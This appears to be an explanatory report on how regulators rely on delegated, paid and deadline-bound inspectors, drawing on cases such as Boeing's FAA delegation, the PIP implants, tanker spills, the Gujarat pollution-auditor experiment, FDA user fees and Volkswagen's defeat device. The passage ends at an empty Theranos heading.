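In its final report, in June 2025, the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

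After the accident, the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage. According to the New York Times, Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed seven of 13. At Spirit, the auditors saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal.

An expert panel required by the 2020 law published its findings that February. It had started work before the accident and didn't investigate it. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish staff through their pay or layoff ranking. It also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently.

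The FAA later alleged that this kind of pressure had continued. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, much less than the price of one aircraft, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a MAX to meet the delivery schedule, though the member had decided that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The case suggests that delegated staff can judge an aircraft independently, but that colleagues may still press them to approve it.

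### Getting the authority back

The FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. It never ended Boeing's delegation as a whole, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said that the two had made comparable findings about production quality. In July 2026 it gave Boeing back the power to certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). By then it had also raised the limit on MAX production to 47 a month. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

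Having the FAA and Boeing take turns inspecting was a sensible test, and better than trusting Boeing's promises. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they might be less strict when the comparisons stop. Similar findings could also mean that both sides missed the same hidden defects. Bedford's plan to inspect earlier in production makes sense after the door plug failure, provided that the FAA moves its inspectors to the production line.

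### Is delegation the problem?

Supporters of delegation argue that the FAA has no realistic alternative. Most aviation regulators delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation was safe if the regulator stayed involved and supervised it properly. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary also found that delegation wasn't broken, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. *Safer Faster Cheaper*, by the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, calls for more delegation so that the FAA can spend its limited resources where the risks are greatest. This is a strong argument for delegating routine work, but it doesn't extend to MCAS, which wasn't routine.

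Critics see delegation as a form of capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the company it regulates. The pressure on Boeing's delegated staff supports this view, but ending delegation wouldn't have removed Boeing's influence over managers at the FAA itself. The House investigators described cases in which those managers sided with Boeing against the agency's engineers, including one about protecting the 787 from lightning.

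A third view, which fits the MCAS case best, is that the main fault lay in what Boeing was required to disclose. The FAA could have inspected or tested anything and taken back any delegated finding, but it had little reason to do so for a system that looked minor on paper. It had only 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliners, so it couldn't have read everything closely enough to discover that the system mattered. Delegation made this worse, because some of the people who knew more were supposed to represent the FAA but didn't tell it.

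Better disclosure rules would have helped much less with the door plug, because Boeing couldn't disclose work that nobody had recorded. To find that kind of problem, inspectors have to watch the work and compare it with the records.

Congress is now considering how far the FAA should delegate the approval of electric air taxis. A bipartisan bill would require the agency to issue guidance on delegation and set expected timelines for certification, according to Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Holland & Knight. One reason to use the manufacturers' engineers is that they may understand the designs far better than the FAA does. But the FAA defends delegation on the grounds that it frees the agency to examine new technology itself, and air taxis are new technology.

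## What happens when the company chooses and pays its inspector?

Boeing's delegated engineers examine aircraft for the FAA but are on Boeing's payroll. Many other manufacturers, and most shipowners, hire a separate firm to inspect them, much as companies hire financial auditors. The firm can turn a client down, but the client chooses it, pays it and can replace it, so a strict inspector may lose work to a lenient one.

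### Notified bodies

A manufacturer that wants to sell a pacemaker or an artificial hip in the EU hires a notified body to certify it, rather than seeking approval from an EU agency. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), each member state that wants notified bodies must appoint an authority to assess, designate and monitor them. A manufacturer can hire any notified body designated for its type of device, in any member state. It can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications, which makes it harder to shop around in secret.

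Annex IX of the European Union regulation requires the manufacturer to authorise "all the necessary audits". It entitles the notified body to the device's technical file, including design calculations, along with quality control reports, test data and staff qualifications. Inspectors must visit at least once a year, and they also visit suppliers where appropriate. At least once every five years they must come unannounced, following a plan they don't disclose to the manufacturer. They then test devices or samples from the production line, or devices they buy on the market.

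A notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict a device's certificate if a sample doesn't match the approved design, and the manufacturer can't legally sell the device without a certificate. The notified body can't impose fines or enter a site by force.

Other rules are meant to keep the inspectors independent, although the manufacturer still pays them. A lead auditor generally can't deal with the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Under European Union law, people who used to work for a manufacturer can't assess it for three years. A complete ban on hiring from the industry would be impractical, because assessors need experience with the technology. Under European Commission guidance, notified bodies should usually recruit people who have designed, made, tested or used such devices.

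### The PIP breast implants

Several of these rules respond to a fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company once among the world's largest makers of breast implants. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but from about 2001 it filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. Surgeons put PIP implants into several hundred thousand women worldwide.

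PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. According to the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It reviewed the design file and the quality system, which described the approved gel. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that staff had about ten days' warning of each visit and hid the evidence beforehand. They could easily hide drums of silicone in that time, but PIP would have found it harder to explain why it had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. An auditor could have compared the two figures in a few hours.

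In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory, discovered the unapproved gel and stopped sales. A British expert group later found that PIP implants were more likely to rupture than other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. PIP had gone bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too.

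One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who wanted €40,000 in damages after having her implants removed. Her case, C-219/15, reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 on the directive in force at the time. The directive allowed notified bodies to make surprise visits, but the court held that they had no general duty to do so, or to test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

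That reading of the word "may" is reasonable, but it gave inspectors an incentive not to look, because a notified body that never opened the purchase ledger was unlikely to find the evidence that would have obliged it to do more. TÜV Rheinland could have visited unannounced at any time, but it had no commercial reason to surprise a paying client.

The court left damages to national law, and national courts disagreed. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim that June, though it held in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a notified body. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. France's highest civil court quashed the Aix ruling in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021, more than 11 years after the regulator stopped sales. In a separate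 case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, or €60 million in total.

### Stricter rules, and a plan to relax them

In 2013 the European Commission acknowledged that notified bodies were interpreting their duties differently and recommended that they make surprise visits at least every three years. The 2017 regulation made these visits compulsory but lengthened the maximum interval to five years. For the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, the yearly checks must now also cover essential materials. Where appropriate, the notified body compares the quantity of these materials the manufacturer bought or made with the number of finished devices, a check that would have exposed PIP.

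The EU may soon loosen these rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to make the device rules simpler and less burdensome. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the proposal would move away from systematic sampling of technical files, which manufacturers describe as laborious, with no obvious gain in safety. The Commission would also decide how notified bodies carry out surprise visits. According to Arthur Cox's *MDR IVDR overview of the Commission's December 2025 proposed amendments*, notified bodies could replace some on-site audits with remote ones. This would make it easier for a company like PIP, which had good paperwork but the wrong drums in its storeroom, to avoid detection.

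Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association, objects, warning of a "cumulative and systematic reduction of preventive regulatory safeguards" (RAPS, *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR/IVDR revision*). Its members earn money from audits and so have an interest in keeping them, but the complaint is still evidence that paid inspectors don't always want less scrutiny of their clients. Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026) suggests a compromise in which the frequency of ordinary audits, surprise audits and file sampling would depend on risk.

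In June the member states' governments had more work to do before they could agree on a position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026). The European Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Classification societies

Ships have had private inspectors for much longer. Classification societies grew out of eighteenth-century marine insurance, when underwriters wanted to know which ships were likely to sink. Today, a classification society publishes technical rules for hulls and machinery, checks a ship's plans and watches its construction. It then surveys the ship every year, and about every five years it does a much more thorough survey that includes measuring how far the steel has corroded. A ship that fails can lose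 its class, which makes it hard to get insurance or cargo.

Classification societies also work for governments. Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, which is responsible for enforcing international safety rules on board. Many flag states have few surveyors of their own, so they authorise classification societies to inspect ships and issue the official certificates. The shipowner usually pays for this work as well as for the society's own surveys.

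An owner who dislikes a surveyor's demands can move the ship to another classification society, a practice known as class hopping. In the 1990s the leading societies agreed to tell the new society about any unfinished repairs when a ship moved. Two tanker disasters then led the EU to regulate the societies more strictly.

The *Erika*, a Maltese-registered tanker built in 1975, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In 1998 it had moved from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to its Italian counterpart, RINA. A RINA surveyor saw corrosion in November 1999 but put off a closer examination until January. In 2008 a French court convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, and fined RINA €175,000. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA also shared liability for about €200 million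 in damages, which would worry a certifier much more than the fine.

The oil tanker *Prestige*, built in 1976 and registered in the Bahamas, began to break up in a storm off north-west Spain in November 2002. It sank six days later, and more than 60,000 tonnes of oil leaked. The American Bureau of Shipping had classed the ship and surveyed it that May. Spain sued the Bureau in New York, but a US appeals court rejected the claim in 2012 because Spain hadn't shown that the Bureau had been reckless. As with the PIP implants, the certifier's liability depended heavily on which country's courts heard the case.

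The EU already had rules on which societies its members could authorise. It tightened them after the *Erika* and replaced them in 2009, partly in response to the *Prestige*. Regulation 391/2009 now works like this:

- **Recognition.** The Commission decides which societies EU members may use, reassesses each at least every two years, and can withdraw recognition.
- **File access.** Societies must give the Commission the information it needs to assess them, and can't use a confidentiality clause in a contract to refuse. Their contracts with owners must also make certificates conditional on letting Commission inspectors on board.
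- **Fines.** The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average yearly turnover from the relevant work over the previous three years.
- **Changing society.** The old society must hand over the ship's complete history. The new one can't issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and repairs.

Under the last rule, an owner can still leave a strict surveyor but loses much of the benefit of doing so. Large tanker spills are now rare, but it is hard to say how much these rules contributed, because double hulls and more port inspections were introduced over the same period.

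### An experiment in Gujarat

Scandals can show that a paid inspector failed, but not whether a different arrangement would have done better. The best evidence on that comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the arrangement for some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and not for others.

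From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit a factory for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

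The study covered 473 factories over two years and randomly put about half of them under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor got a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the factory.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without warning.
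4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The average payment stayed the same in the second year, since

0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors put only 7% of factories above the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. Repeat checks put 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where they would attract little attention:

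| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat checks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

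Factories under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary between factories. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and mostly from cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut its power for going slightly over a limit, but usually did when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

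The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new system got all of them. Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together raised the pollution that auditors reported by about 0.22 standard deviations at the start of the first year. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy a year later, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The factories are unlikely to have become dirtier on that date, so the auditors had probably become more honest. But they had also just learned how their first year's readings compared with the repeat checks, and the researchers had just reassigned auditors. The new pay, the feedback and the reassignment could each have contributed to the rise.

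There is weaker, suggestive evidence that the repeat checks helped. When the researchers began to check factories under the old system as well, auditors whose work had just been rechecked reported more accurately at those factories. Duflo and colleagues rely on economic reasoning for the other parts. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Checks alone would also do less if factories could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in clients.

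The reform seems to have been worth its cost, with tentative estimates of about $1,300 in costs and $7,300 in benefits per factory. But it lasted only two years, and if it had run longer, the people doing the repeat checks might have started taking bribes too.

Observational evidence from other industries points the same way. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if the factory was paying for the audit, and also if they had audited that factory before.

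In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for private environmental auditors that provide for assigning auditors at random and let the government set their fees. If an official inspector's report conflicts with the auditor's, the official report prevails. But another clause refers to audits that the project's owner assigns, and auditors have the right to enter premises and take samples only for work the government assigns. The rules provide for monitoring auditors but don't require random repeat checks. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

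### When private inspection makes sense

As with delegation at the FAA, the main argument for private inspectors is that governments don't have enough of their own. Raji and colleagues found that American public inspectors are short of staff, so they often wait for a complaint or a sign of risk instead of examining everyone. A classification society has surveyors in ports worldwide, which a small flag state couldn't afford. Private firms can also pay specialists more than a civil service can, and spread their work over many clients and countries.

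Private inspectors are also supposed to be faster, because a firm that charges fees can hire more people when demand rises, but this hasn't always happened. After the EU tightened its medical device rules, there were too few notified bodies to recertify existing products in time. In 2023 the EU had to extend the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to avoid shortages. Governments that raise the standards for private inspectors may have to wait before enough inspectors can meet them.

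Some economists expect reputation to keep private inspectors honest, since a big firm has more to lose from a scandal than from losing one client. This is probably partly right, but TÜV Rheinland was a big firm with a reputation to protect, and it still didn't open PIP's ledger.

Who pays the inspector probably matters less than whether the company can punish an honest report and whether anyone checks the inspector's work. In shipping, owners choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships, but governments also inspect foreign ships in their ports and can detain unsafe ones. European port authorities publish figures on how often each society's ships are detained for faults that its surveyors should have caught, so a lenient society gets a bad public record.

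Repeat checks work best when the right answer is clear. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a new implant's benefits outweigh its risks, so a disagreement is weak evidence that one of them was lenient. In such cases, paying inspectors for accuracy and proving negligence afterwards are both harder, and the case for having a public body choose the inspector is stronger.

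## What do review deadlines and user fees do to the depth of inspection?

American drug companies pay for the review of their own products, much as device makers pay notified bodies in the EU. But they can't choose a more lenient reviewer than the FDA, and they pay the same fee whether or not it approves the drug. In return for the fees, the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a set date. The main worry is therefore that its staff will run out of time.

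Congress set up this arrangement in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) because reviews were slow. According to BIO (2026), an industry lobby group, the median review took 29 months in the late 1980s, and more than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first.

### What companies pay

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Companies also pay a yearly programme fee of $416,857 for each approved product, up to a limit. The base revenue for the year is about $1.5 billion, according to RAPS. In recent years, industry fees of all kinds have paid for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

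By law, programme fees, which companies pay on approved products, supply 80% of PDUFA revenue, and application fees supply the other 20% (Federal Register (2024)). Approving more products brings the FDA little extra revenue, because it works out how much it needs and then sets the fees to match. An extra approval mostly lowers everyone else's fee.

The industry has more influence when the law is renewed every five years. The FDA negotiates its review goals with drug companies and sends the result to Congress. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and without a new one the FDA would lose the fees that pay many of its reviewers. The FDA published the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The proposal generally keeps the existing review times. It would let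 the FDA extend a deadline once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

### The drug review clock

For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review goes like this:

1. **Filing.** The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the FDA can refuse to file it.
2. **Review.** The FDA aims to decide within 10 months of the end of those 60 days. The goal is six months for a priority drug, one that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Counting from submission, the goals are therefore about 12 and eight months.
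3. **Extension.** If the company sends in major new evidence, such as a large safety study, the FDA can add three months, but only once per cycle.
4. **Decision.** The FDA either approves the drug or ends the cycle with a rejection, the complete response letter. If the company resubmits, the FDA aims to respond within two months if the changes are minor and six if they are major (RAPS).

The FDA promises to meet these goals for 90% of applications. If it misses a deadline, the review continues and the drug stays off the market. No law requires the FDA to meet the deadline, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out in 2008. But the FDA has to report its results to Congress, and a company whose decision is late will complain, so reviewers feel pressure to finish on time.

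Inspectors have to fit their factory visits into the same timetable. If they can't reach a factory before the goal date, the FDA has to miss the goal, send a complete response letter or approve the drug without the visit.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tested whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. They found that after 1992, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

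| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn. But the confidence intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, and moving a handful between groups could change the result.

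Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, and two colleagues replied that the study had the wrong dates for some drugs. Using the agency's records, they found no statistically significant difference in safety. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledged errors and published a correction, but maintained that the pattern was still there. The original odds ratios therefore shouldn't be taken at face value.

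In 2012 Carpenter and three new co-authors published a fuller analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

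Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) found a similar result when they followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to the deadline had about 1.9 times as many later safety events as the others. But products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Reviewers may approve the easy cases quickly and run out of time on the hard ones.

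That also suggests an innocent explanation for the pattern. A drug with worrying side effects takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline. It is also more likely to cause trouble later, however carefully reviewers examine it. This probably explains some of the difference, but it is less likely to explain all of it in Carpenter's first study, because the comparison group included drugs that ran past the deadline, which were presumably at least as hard to judge.

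Even if deadlines cause some bad approvals, PDUFA may still have saved lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. These figures cover the whole law, including the extra reviewers that the fees paid for. An earlier study by Carpenter and others found that the number of staff explained much of the faster reviews, and whether fees or taxes paid for them mattered little. If that is right, Congress could have gotten many of the benefits by hiring more reviewers without setting deadlines.

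### Patent examiners with less time

In drug reviews, the effect of time is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) had a better test, using American patent examiners. An examiner gets about 19 hours per application on average, but the allowance shrinks with every promotion, and the most senior examiners get roughly half the time of the most junior. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers and found that after a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality.

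Examiners also gain experience over time, but experience should grow gradually, whereas the time allowance drops on the day of promotion. This difference makes the result fairly strong evidence that examiners with less time let more through.

Lessons from patent review may not apply fully to drug review, because the two laws have opposite defaults. An American patent applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it, and finding one takes time. A drug company, however, has to prove that its drug is safe and effective. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can send a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its current form. A shortage of time could therefore lead to wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, and both harm patients.

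Patent fees also create a financial incentive to approve applications, which drug fees mostly don't. The patent office gets much of its money from fees it collects only after granting a patent, including fees to keep the patent in force. In a 2013 study, Frakes and Wasserman found that after the office came to depend almost entirely on fees, it granted relatively more of the kinds of patent that brought in the most money.

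### Drug reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promised some companies a decision in one to two months. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority, such as affordability or moving production to the United States. Voucher holders could submit applications in parts and had more contact with FDA staff, so reviewers could start work before the review period began. A council of senior officials discussed the reviewers' recommendations.

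By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers for drugs and approved 12 of those drugs, some at least eight months sooner than usual. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the FDA has stopped moving the programme forward. The agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Martin Makary, left in May, and career scientists again control the timing of the nine remaining reviews. The health department says the pilot is still running.

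Critics suspected that the FDA favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example on prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report. Supporters can point out that the approval standards were the same as for other drugs. It is too early to tell whether the reviews missed anything, because safety problems can take years to appear. Even then, 12 drugs would be a very small sample.

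### Eighteen months for a reactor

The NRC charges companies by the hour for reviewing their applications. In a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump argued that this rewards the agency for being slow. The order calls for a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and a cap on the fees for each review.

The fee caps became final in June 2026, but the deadline isn't yet binding. The NRC has adopted 18 months as its milestone for finishing the safety evaluation and has left deadlines for final decisions to a future rule. The NRC's 18 months start only after it accepts an application as complete, while the order's deadline runs from the first required step.

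Three advanced reactor projects got construction permits in 2026:

- **Kemmerer, Wyoming.** TerraPower applied in March 2024, and the NRC originally planned to finish in August 2026. In July 2025 it moved its target to the end of that year. It missed this by three months but still finished five months ahead of the original plan, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.
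- **Clinch River, Tennessee.** The review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026)).
- **Long Mott, Texas.** The NRC issued the permit in November on its 18-month schedule, about 19 months after the company applied.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says these cases prove that the agency can do rigorous reviews on a predictable schedule. They show that it can be quick, but it is harder to judge whether the reviews were rigorous. In *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor*, the Union of Concerned Scientists alleges that political pressure led staff to curtail the Kemmerer review. All three reactors need a separate operating licence before they can run, so the NRC has another chance to find problems, although design changes will be more expensive by then.

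The fee cap could discourage the NRC from following up when a reviewer finds something unexpected. Under hourly billing, the applicant pays for the extra work. Once the fees reach the cap, the applicant stops paying, so the NRC has a financial reason not to pursue the question. Without a cap, though, hourly billing gives the agency no financial reason to drop a pointless question.

### Three kinds of deadline

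A deadline also affects how readily the company hands over evidence, depending on what happens when time runs out. The FDA's goals are targets, so a late review continues. Under some other laws, an application counts as approved if the regulator doesn't respond in time. A third kind of deadline pauses whenever the regulator is waiting for the company.

Suppose a regulator has 300 days to review a product. On day 250, it asks for a safety study's raw data, which will take 50 days to analyse. The company has the data ready but could stall for 50 days.

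| Deadline | If the company sends the data at once | If the company stalls for 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Decision on day 300 | Decision on day 350 if the regulator waits, or on day 300 without the data if it puts the target first |
| Silence means approval | Decision on day 300 | Approval on day 300 with the data unread, unless the regulator objects in time |
| Clock stops | Decision on day 300 | Decision on day 350, after the regulator has read the data |

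Now suppose that each day of sales is worth $1 million to the company. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the data will lead to a rejection, which would cost it $800 million. Letting the regulator read the data therefore has an expected cost of

0.2 × $800 million = $160 million.

If the review clock stops while the regulator waits for data, the regulator will read the data anyway, so the company should send it at once. Stalling would only delay sales by 50 days in the 80% of cases where the product is approved, at an average cost of $40 million. If silence means approval and the regulator doesn't object, stalling costs the company nothing and avoids the whole $160 million.

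With a target, the company has to guess what the regulator will do. Let *p* be the chance that it approves the product on day 300 without the data. Stalling pays if

160*p* > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 20%.

So a target works well only if the regulator is willing to miss it. It works even better if the regulator can refuse approval and make the company start a new cycle, as the FDA can. If the new cycle took 180 days, stalling would cost the company $144 million whenever the regulator held firm, and stalling would be profitable only if *p* were above about 47%. The example leaves out fines and prosecution for withholding evidence, which would make stalling less attractive under all three rules.

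Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and told the company that its application was incomplete. When it resubmitted, the 60 days started again, and she kept asking for more evidence. The company was still waiting in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

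Kelsey had in effect suspended the deadline for automatic approval, but this took a stubborn reviewer. The FDA still uses automatic approval for starting human trials. A company can begin testing a drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency tells it to wait. This carries less risk than automatic approval for sale, because a trial involves far fewer people and the FDA can halt it later.

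The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new drug, but the clock stops while the company answers its questions. A regulator can abuse this by asking for data it doesn't need in order to gain time. To prevent this, the American reactor order allows the clock to stop only for "applicant failure". That would cover a company that ignores a request, but perhaps not one that needs six months to run a test nobody had thought of before. The second case may be more common with a new kind of reactor, and if the clock kept running, the NRC would have to decide without the test, refuse the application or miss its deadline.

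## How have companies hidden defects and fraud from inspectors?

A company that wants to deceive its inspectors will try to make them think they have seen everything. Unlike a regulator waiting for a safety study, they then don't know that anything is missing. Volkswagen, Theranos, Wirecard and Ranbaxy all deceived inspectors this way for years, each with a different method.

### Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

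A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States, and a separate approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. Its application includes results from emissions tests, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. The carmaker must also disclose any feature that changes how well the emissions controls work. A feature that weakens them in normal driving without a good reason is a "defeat device", and the EPA won't certify a car that has one.

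Around 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that met new American limits on nitrogen oxides and also appealed to customers. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that they wrote software that recognised the emissions test by its sequence of speeds. The emissions controls worked properly during a test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. When engineers objected, a senior manager told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

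In 2012, parts began to fail in Volkswagen customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning, since nobody steers during a test on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to cars already on the road during maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

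An inspector watching these tests would have seen genuine measurements of a real car. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

The road tests revealed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and spent more than a year giving CARB false explanations and offering fixes that didn't address the real cause. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and then the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015, managers approved a script for the next meeting that concealed the defeat device, but one employee ignored the script and told CARB that the cars controlled emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat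 device two weeks later.

The threat was powerful because Volkswagen couldn't sell the new cars until it satisfied the regulators, who didn't have to prove fraud first. But a similar threat failed with a larger engine made by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. CARB said it wouldn't approve the 2016 cars with that engine until Audi confirmed they didn't have the same problem. Audi falsely said so on 24 March 2015, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Withholding a certificate pressures a company to answer, but the regulator still needs its own evidence to tell whether the answer is true.

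While Volkswagen was preparing to confess to cheating on US diesel emissions tests, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Since 2017, the EU has required road tests before it approves a new type of car. In these tests, cars could initially emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because road measurements are less precise. A road test can easily catch a car that emits 40 times the limit, but it might miss one that cheats by a few per cent.

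### Theranos: a tour of the wrong laboratory

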